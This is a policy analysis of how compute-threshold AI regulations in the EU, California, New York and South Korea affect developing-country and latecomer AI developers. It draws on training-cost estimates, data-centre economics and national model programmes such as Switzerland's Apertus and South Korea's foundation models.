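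According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, five American technology companies were on course to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster alone had cost over $7 billion by June 2025, and the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. At that rate, if a government took three years to raise the money for today's largest cluster, the leading cluster would by then cost almost seven times as much.

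Early leads also tend to grow. Companies with more users collect more data, chip makers improve with practice, and skilled people move to where others like them already work. According to the World Bank, the United States had a net gain of about 197 leading AI researchers and inventors a month between 2011 and 2024, while India had a net loss of about 200 a month. India still had the second-largest number in 2025, around 50,000, so it seems to struggle more to keep such people than to produce them.

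Countries can progress to more advanced chips, though slowly. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and making simpler chips before a Malaysian firm, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip in August 2025.

### Why cheap electricity has not been enough

Data centres use a lot of electricity, so selling computation abroad looks like a promising way into the industry for developing countries with plentiful, cheap power. Lokshin (2026) built a trade model of 85 countries to find out why so few have managed it, and published the results in July as a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*.

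The model starts with the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, which depends on hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are. He then adds the costs of serving a customer abroad, including latency and a "sovereignty premium". Latency is the delay as data crosses the network, and it matters for answering users' requests but not for training. The sovereignty premium represents a buyer's distrust of the country where the computing takes place.

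Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the unit cost and is priced much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers. But once Lokshin adds a sovereignty premium to reflect distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, these producers lose nearly all of their potential exports. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2.00 to produce in a rich country and $1.75 in a poorer one. If the buyer treats the political risk as equivalent to a 15% surcharge, the poorer country's hour effectively costs $2.01.

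The cost of credit also matters more than the cost of electricity. Lokshin compares the large cloud companies of OECD countries with developing-country operators that raise money locally. If the local operators' cost of capital is ten percentage points higher, each GPU-hour costs them about $0.29 more, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about 7 million chip-hours on the earlier assumptions, so expensive credit would add about $2 million to its $14 million cost, while the full electricity spread would add only about $500,000.

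Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, meaning enforceable data rules, stable regulation, power contracts that investors can rely on, access to finance and good political relations with buyers. Investment so far fits this explanation. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies despite middling costs. Armenia, where a $4 billion project is installing 50,000 GPUs, suggests that a small country can sometimes overcome this constraint.

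The precise results deserve some caution. The notes in Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) list several inputs as the author's own estimates, including each country's data-centre capacity and grid reliability. The model is also about exports, so it applies less directly to a national laboratory that trains an AI model for its own country. Such a laboratory has no foreign customers to reassure, although it pays the same price for chips and may have to borrow at local rates.

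Cheap power is also of little use if it arrives late. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries and found that speed mattered more than electricity prices. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, opening a year late would cost $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW data centre, whereas OpenAI switched on the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. A country may have low electricity prices and still be unable to connect a large new customer, which helps to reconcile Lokshin's findings with the argument in Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* that AI infrastructure is fundamentally an energy problem.

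### What governments can afford

David Grigorian argued against relying on governments to make up for scarce private capital in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, November 2026). Public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies. Governments also often measure the full budgetary cost of such policies poorly. Grigorian thinks developing countries can still benefit by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use existing AI productively.

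The cost of a tax holiday for a data centre is easy to miss because it does not appear as spending, but it can reduce revenue for decades. The World Bank cites one that exempts foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators until 2047, and warns that countries may undercut each other with increasingly generous offers. Bove (2026), in *Before AI gains materialize*, also reports a warning from the credit-rating agency Moody's that governments will have to manage AI spending and debt before the economic gains arrive.

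Outside money fills little of the gap. Arab News' *How developing countries can make the most of AI* notes that domestic venture capital is scarce in many developing economies and that information and communications technology receives barely 2% of aid for trade.

This is a strong argument against building another Colossus, but a much weaker one against a single large training run. Many indebted governments could pay the $14 million in chip rent for a 10^25 FLOP run if they considered it a priority. Lack of money therefore better explains why latecomers do not train the best models than why they would stay below the EU threshold.

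### Where AI compute is located

Most countries have little AI compute on their own territory. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) mapped the infrastructure of nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market. They distinguish three levels of sovereignty: how much AI compute is in a country, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the nationality of those that make its chips.

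ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Only 24 of those countries, about one in eight of the UN's 193 member states, had infrastructure suitable for training.

An earlier census by the same researchers, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), found GPUs in 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52. That census covered only six cloud companies, so some of the increase to 33 countries may come from counting more providers.

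Counting regions understates the concentration because some are far larger than others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the 2025 shares of high-performance AI compute at around 75% for the United States, 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union. More recent projections show little sign of a shift towards poorer regions. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) places over 90% of leading firms' projected AI capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific, leaving less than 10% for the rest of the world, including Africa and South America.

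A laboratory in a country with no accelerators can still rent them abroad, so these maps are a better guide to who controls AI compute than to who can use it. Hosting a data centre does not give a country full control over it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya. Kenya could tax and regulate it, but an American company would run it.

### How rules can make scarcity worse

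A licence requirement makes no difference to a developer that could never afford the chips, but it may be decisive for one that can only just afford them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that debt-financed projects often have to secure the money in advance, and that interest accumulating during a delay can force the parties to renegotiate or abandon the deal. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and then waits six months for a licence. At 8% interest, the wait costs about $4 million. For a company with poorer credit that pays 18%, a rate that reflects the ten-point gap in Lokshin's example, it costs about $9 million.

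Lost revenue can be a bigger problem than interest. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs the American site about $178 million. That figure applies to delays of any kind and is not an estimate of how long licences take.

A licence delay also matters little if the project is waiting for something else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre in Germany takes 42 months to open, and chips typically arrive near the end of construction. If a similar project elsewhere needed a six-month licence, the operator could apply while waiting for its grid connection and might lose no time. The delay would matter most where the building and the power were ready.

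Export controls could also undermine the assumption that hardware costs the same everywhere. If restrictions forced a buyer to pay a middleman 20% more for hardware, its total costs would rise by about 18%, since hardware accounts for 90% of them. That is about as large as the difference in production costs between countries. If the seller could not get an export licence, cheap power and good credit would not help the buyer.

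Lokshin includes regulation among the frictions that can cancel a low-cost country's advantage, and says computing is more sensitive to small policy frictions than any other tradable sector. Regulation can also help latecomers, because enforceable data rules are part of what makes a country credible to buyers. Most of the improvements he has in mind are up to the host government, but political relations with buyers are partly outside its control. An American licence requirement might make foreign customers more wary of a country, as well as making chips harder to get.

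For developers who remain below the thresholds, the third view is therefore more persuasive about duties to test and report than about access controls.

Poverty may even make access controls more important. In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. They can adapt small, cheap tools to local needs. But many of those tools rely on models that others have built, and the World Bank warns that geopolitics or companies releasing fewer open models could restrict access to those models.

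Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that governments can now revoke other countries' access to frontier AI, and that all but a handful of states can build only a partial replacement. A country with enough money and expertise might respond to a cut-off by training its own model, but others would have to find another supplier or do without.

### Four questions that divide the three views

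The disagreement between the three views largely comes down to four factual questions:

1. **Whom do the laws cover?** Defenders of thresholds need the heavy duties to fall on only a few large developers.
2. **How near are latecomers to the thresholds?** If national AI programmes train models far below them, the duties do not affect those programmes yet. The third view would also need to show that money and infrastructure are what keep them there.
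3. **Do the thresholds move down?** The critics' falling-threshold argument fails if regulators raise the thresholds or leave them alone, although a fixed threshold can still catch more developers through drift.
4. **Do access controls bind below the thresholds?** If they change what latecomers can buy, rent or use, small developers are constrained whatever happens to the thresholds. If they change very little, the case for money and infrastructure as the real limits becomes much stronger.

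## Which developers the threshold laws cover

The defenders' claim that heavy duties fall on only a few large developers is mostly right in California, New York and South Korea, because those duties start at 10^26 FLOP there. All three also have further conditions that help latecomers. The claim is weaker in the EU, which has no such conditions. Heavy duties there start at 10^25 FLOP, lighter duties start at 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission can impose the heavy duties on a model below the 10^25 threshold.

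| Law | Main compute threshold | Revenue test | Maximum fine | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | none | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | $1 million per violation | the state legislature |
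| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | the state legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus two other conditions | none for the safety duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) | the government, by presidential decree |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other three already apply.

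### The EU's two levels of duties

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reprinted in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class. Out-Law's 2025 legal analysis, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, describes the duties that follow. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, reduce the model's risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. There is no revenue test, so a non-profit laboratory whose model exceeds the threshold has the same duties as Google.

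These duties may already apply to more than a handful of developers. In 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that "large numbers of models" had probably passed the threshold. One company can release several models, so the number of developers is smaller, but his remark fits poorly with the Commission's original aim of covering a few companies.

The lighter duties apply to models trained with much less compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 in chip rental, which many universities could afford.

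Article 53 of the Act requires developers of these models to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are in the systemic-risk class.

The maximum fine at both levels is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so for most latecomers the maximum is €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and could impose much less.

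The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Public bodies count as providers, and so do developers who give their models away. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there, unless the model is open-source and outside the systemic-risk class.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so without a new law, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block.

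### California and New York

The enacted text of SB 53, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Developers in both groups must publish a short report when they release a frontier model, with details such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. The whistleblower rules also cover concerns about a frontier developer's smaller models, but they do not apply to a company with no model above 10^26.

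Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

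SB 53's civil penalties apply only to this second group. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report a serious accident, but would not face the $1 million penalty for failing to do so.

An earlier version of the bill would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to address opposition concerns, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

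The department must consider whether the definitions still reflect models and developers at the frontier, which would be a reason to raise the compute threshold as training runs grow. But the legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Latecomers are therefore exempt for now, but the exemption is not guaranteed to last.

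New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from SB 53 but ended up close to it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected when she signed the act in December 2025 that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original article with one that uses California's compute threshold and revenue test. It also removes the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

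Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two laws. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This is a little like a licence, but the text does not make a filing depend on the model passing a safety test.

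New York's law covers a foreign developer's frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no equivalent limit, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California. New York exempts academic research only at accredited colleges and universities in the state, so a foreign university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it there would not be exempt.

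New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the law and may add reporting requirements. The law does not expressly allow the office to change the 10^26 threshold. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report in which it can recommend amendments.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only if a system meets three conditions, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The developer must have used at least 10^26 FLOP, and the system must be state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

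The state-of-the-art condition could exempt a latecomer that reaches 10^26 well after the leaders, so the Korean rule's coverage can change as the frontier advances even though its compute threshold is fixed. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree, argued that the government had narrowed the rules to cover as few entities as possible.

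The drawback is that a developer cannot tell from its compute alone whether it is covered. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute as a crude measure but still want clear criteria. They think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

A covered developer must run a risk-management programme throughout the model's life and update its record of risks every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess those risks. Eichen adds that the developer must report a safety incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours, with follow-up reports after 7 and 15 days. These details come largely from non-binding ministry guidelines that interpret the law.

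The fines are very small compared with the cost of a frontier model. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a company can be fined for failing to notify users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative, or ignoring a corrective order. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, with exceptions for serious cases such as loss of life.

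Foreign developers come under the Act if their systems may affect users in South Korea. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim lists the conditions under which a company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative. Any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won;
- more than a million daily users in South Korea.

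The second condition is the easiest for a latecomer to meet, since 10 billion won is only about $6.6 million at the exchange rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. None of the three conditions depends on training compute. The duties to tell users about generative AI and to label its output do not depend on it either, and they apply to the company that provides the service.

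The 10^26 figure is in the Act's enforcement decree, so the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly.

### Duties for developers below the main threshold

The Commission can place an individual model in the systemic-risk class even if its training compute was below 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, training data, capability test results and number of users. Another criterion is impact on the market, which counts as high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

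Designation is therefore a risk for a latecomer whose model is unusually good or popular, and much less of a risk for one whose model has mediocre results and few European users. Out-Law said it was highly likely that the Commission would consider designating an app as mainstream as the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, regardless of training compute.

A firm can also take on duties by modifying someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2.8 million in chip rental on the earlier assumptions. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute.

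If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. The threshold is then a third of that number. For an ordinary model this is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a server with eight H100s could perform in four months.

South Korea's guidelines on modification could cover much smaller projects. Eichen reports that a firm may become responsible for a frontier model if it substantially changes one. Substantial changes include retraining at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that alters the model's scope or risks, and integrating the model into a high-impact system, such as one that screens job applicants. None of these requires much compute, so a small company that downloaded a frontier model and adapted it for hiring in South Korea could take on safety duties.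 This can happen only with the most advanced models, because the original model must meet all three conditions.

The California and New York laws count fine-tuning differently, adding the compute used for any later modification to that of the original training run. Both define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the 10^26 threshold. This wording suggests that a small firm fine-tuning someone else's model does not have to count the original developer's compute as its own, though the rule for calculating the total could be read to mean that it does. No court in either state has had to settle the question.

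New York's original law would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of the main threshold. But the law would have applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, so it would have covered small models made by rich companies but few made by start-ups.

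New York's amended law has no distillation clause, so a latecomer that uses 10^24 FLOP to distil a leading model now has no duties under either state's law. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, contains the same distillation test as New York's original law.

### American federal rules and bills

One federal rule already uses compute thresholds, but it applies to investors. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the rule prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 FLOP if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving systems above 10^23 FLOP.

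These thresholds can therefore determine who may fund a Chinese developer. This burden differs in kind from testing and disclosure because the developer cannot remove it by filing a report.

The three federal bills on frontier AI would impose much stronger duties than the state laws, but none has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

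| Bill | Main effect on developers | Is compute the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | sponsors stress large spending on AI research and development |
| MONITOR Act | government approval before release of an advanced model | unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | unclear |

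The missing definitions could decide whether latecomers are covered. The draft bill that Sacks attacked in October used a compute threshold of 10^25. If Congress combined that threshold with the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a latecomer could need American permission for a model that no American state currently regulates as a frontier model. The same latecomer would probably be exempt under a threshold of 10^26 or a high spending test.

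### One laboratory under every law

A laboratory backed by the government of a middle-income country other than China might train a language model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, intending to offer it abroad. Under the earlier assumptions, the run would need about 6,500 H100s for 90 days, which would cost $28 million to rent.

The laboratory has no duties under the California and New York frontier laws, whatever its revenue, because its training compute is a fifth of the 10^26-operation threshold. It could spend another $112 million on chip rental before reaching that threshold.

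South Korea's safety duties do not apply either, again because the model is below 10^26. If the laboratory runs its own chatbot for Korean users, it must tell them that they are using AI and label the output. If it sells the model to a Korean company that runs the chatbot, that company has these duties instead. The laboratory may still have to appoint a local representative if it earns 10 billion won from AI services, far less than it spent on training.

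The EU treats the same model as a potential systemic risk because its training compute is twice the threshold. To offer the model there, the laboratory must notify the Commission, appoint a representative, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and meet the security requirements. State ownership does not exempt the laboratory, nor does offering the model for free. A fine could reach €15 million, more than half the cost of the training run.

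The laboratory could try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, but success would remove only the heavier duties. The model would still be well above 10^23, so the laboratory would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It would also need technical documentation unless it released the model as open source.

Once it has trained the model, the laboratory can avoid the EU rules altogether only by staying out of the EU market. The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public site for download as placing it on the market, so an unrestricted worldwide release would bring the laboratory under the Act even if it had no European office or customers.

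Sales to companies elsewhere can have the same effect. If a Brazilian firm builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, the guidelines normally treat the laboratory as the model's provider. The laboratory can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The Brazilian firm would then become the provider and take on the duties itself, so it might choose another model.

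The laboratory could have avoided the automatic presumption by planning a run just under 10^25 FLOP, but it would still have faced the lighter duties and possible designation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers who stop training early to avoid regulation will release models that are more prone to error and bias.

The laboratory could also have started from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose it spent the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP modifying a systemic-risk model that had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is more than a third of the original compute, so the EU would normally treat the laboratory as the provider of a new systemic-risk model. If the original had taken 10^26 FLOP, the same work would be only a fifth of the original compute, and the laboratory would normally avoid the duties of such a provider. In South Korea, however, retraining a state-of-the-art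 model this extensively could still make the laboratory responsible for the safety duties.

The laboratory's legal position in the United States would change if it later trained a model above 10^26. New York's definition of a "person" lists companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so the law might not cover a laboratory inside a ministry but probably would cover a state-owned company.

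The revenue test might also protect a state-owned laboratory less than a start-up. Both states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including companies under common control. Read literally, this could include a national oil company owned by the same government, whose sales alone could put the laboratory over $500 million.

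## How close national AI programmes come to the thresholds

Some governments now pay for sovereign AI programmes, which aim to train or host models under national control. Training the largest Swiss model took about two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. South Korea's national models took between a tenth and a quarter of it, and a Saudi model may have exceeded it. All of these models are far below 10^26 FLOP, where the frontier duties of California, New York and South Korea begin.

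| Model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, cumulative | Switzerland | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% | 7.6% |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% | 2.0% |
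| A.X K2 | South Korea | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Aramco Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | – | – | 1.1 × 10^25 | 110% | 11% |
| Mistral Large | France | – | – | 1.1 × 10^25 | 110% | 11% |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | – | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 21% |

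The Swiss and Korean figures come directly from the developers or from applying the usual formula to what they have published. The last three are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute. Mistral is a private firm, not a national programme, but it shows how far a late-starting company can get.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. As Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report, the larger version is a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives:

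6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers' own figure is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. They calculated it with a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the network, including the comparisons between tokens in the same text. The simple formula leaves out these comparisons because their number depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. The gap is well within the 30% margin that the EU allows.

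*Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a slide presentation by one of the project's leaders (Schlag, 2026), reports that training took three months on 4,096 GH200 chips, which contain the same kind of processor as the H100. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. The developers' figure implies that average utilisation was only about 21%. Switzerland therefore had enough hardware in 2025 to cross the threshold with a more efficient run of the same length.

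Apertus has moved closer to the threshold since then. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement from the organisation that hosts Apertus internationally, reports that version 1.5 continued the training of the 70-billion-parameter model with another 2 trillion tokens. That adds about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the EU counts compute cumulatively, the total is now about 7.6 × 10^24, not counting the extra training that taught the model to reason through problems. Roughly 6 trillion more tokens would bring it to the 10^25 threshold. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, says the team plans regular updates over the coming years, so Apertus could cross the threshold without ever doing a frontier-scale training run.

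Apertus 2.0 may reach the threshold first. In May 2026 Schlag described it as up to ten times larger than the first version and due later that year. The official roadmap now lists it for 2027, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*. Its training compute may grow less than tenfold. According to the slides, running costs will stay the same, which suggests a mixture-of-experts model with many more parameters in total but about as many active ones. With 70 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 24 trillion tokens. If training compute did grow tenfold, to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would occupy all 11,000 GH200s in Alps, the centre's supercomputer, for about six months at 40% utilisation.

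The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 already matters to Apertus, which used 67 times that much compute. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they filtered their training data to comply with the data provisions of the AI Act and similar regulations. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including from older copies of the web. According to Schlag, this removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The developers also present the filtering as a matter of principle, so they might have done much of it anyway. Still, they took the EU's lighter duties into account when designing a national model that remains below the threshold for the heavier ones.

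### South Korea's national models

South Korea's government supplies several companies with Nvidia chips to build national foundation models, and drops teams after each round of evaluation. Two of the companies have published their compute figures.

LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 23 billion active parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. This exactly matches the formula's result, so the figure was probably calculated the same way rather than measured independently.

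SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) worked from the hardware instead. The company planned for 1,024 H200 chips running for 75 days at 384 trillion operations a second each:

1,024 × (75 × 86,400 seconds) × (3.84 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The assumed speed is about 39% of the chip's peak, close to the 40% used throughout these estimates. The company later increased the number of chips to 1,536, so the original plan does not exactly match the run. The model's 33 billion active parameters and roughly 10 trillion tokens give a lower total of 2.0 × 10^24. Both figures are at most about a quarter of the EU threshold.

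All the Korean models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which keeps their compute low for their size. A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1, has 688 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Apertus, but uses only 33 billion for each token. Its training run took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same size would have needed about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to process the same data, more than three times the EU threshold.

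That is also about 15% less than A.X K1 took, although SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) records better results for the newer model on every test, by more than 30 percentage points on some. The company had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data, about twice what it could process with the compute and time available, so it selected the most useful half. A national programme can evidently produce a much better model without moving any closer to a threshold. But with more chips and time, SK Telecom would presumably have trained on more data.

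LG AI Research gives a similar account of the country as a whole, saying that shortages of AI chips and specialised data centres limited Korean developers to models with tens of billions of parameters until the government stepped in. This is good evidence that infrastructure is the main limit, at least in a rich country with a strong electronics industry.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller run, with 15 billion active parameters and about 12 trillion tokens, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To save compute, Upstage copied about 2.3% of the new model's parameters from its predecessor. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, copying cut the data needed to reach a given prediction error from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. That saving is less than 0.1% of 12 trillion tokens, but the trial covered only the beginning of training, and the gap between the runs with and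 without copying was still widening.

Two other Korean models have no published token count, but their active parameter counts make it very unlikely that either reached 10^25 FLOP. LG AI Research built K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 37 billion active parameters, by enlarging the original K-EXAONE and continuing to train it, according to the model's download page, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*. Even counting all the compute used for the original, K-EXAONE 2.0 would have needed another 38 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times what the original used. Motif 3, from the small company Motif Technologies, has 13.2 billion active parameters and would have needed about 126 trillion tokens.

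Motif 3 also shows that compute is only loosely related to performance among models of this size. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that it scored 47 on a widely used index of AI ability, ahead of Solar Open 2 (37), A.X K2 (35) and K-EXAONE 2.0 (31), although it has the fewest active parameters of the four. Motif still left the competition in August 2026 because the government's evaluation also included expert and user ratings.

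South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times the compute that SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, so they do not apply to the country's national models. The EU's lighter duties could apply, since all four Korean models in the table used more than ten times the 10^23 FLOP at which those duties start.

The Korean government does not think the present scale is enough. Money Today (2026) reports that the science ministry is considering a major restructuring of the project because Korean models lag behind the global frontier. If the restructuring leads to much larger training runs, the 10^25 threshold could begin to matter to Korean firms that sell in Europe.

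### Saudi Arabia, Mistral and the models above 10^25

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that, by its estimates, used at least 10^25 FLOP. It looked at recent releases from leading laboratories, the top scorers on common tests, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

Grouping the 33 models by developer gives a better idea of who would face the EU's heavier duties. Of the 12 developers, seven American companies trained 26 models, three Chinese companies trained four, Mistral trained two, and the Saudi state oil company Aramco trained one. The list has no models from India, Japan, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland or South Korea. Schlag names the Emirati K2 models and Singapore's SEA-LION among the publicly backed projects that, like Apertus, share everything about their models, but neither is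 on the list.

A country missing from the list may still have trained a model above the threshold. The search through test results looked for models that matched the weakest ones already known to exceed 10^25, such as the original GPT-4, so it could miss a latecomer that used a lot of compute inefficiently. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55.

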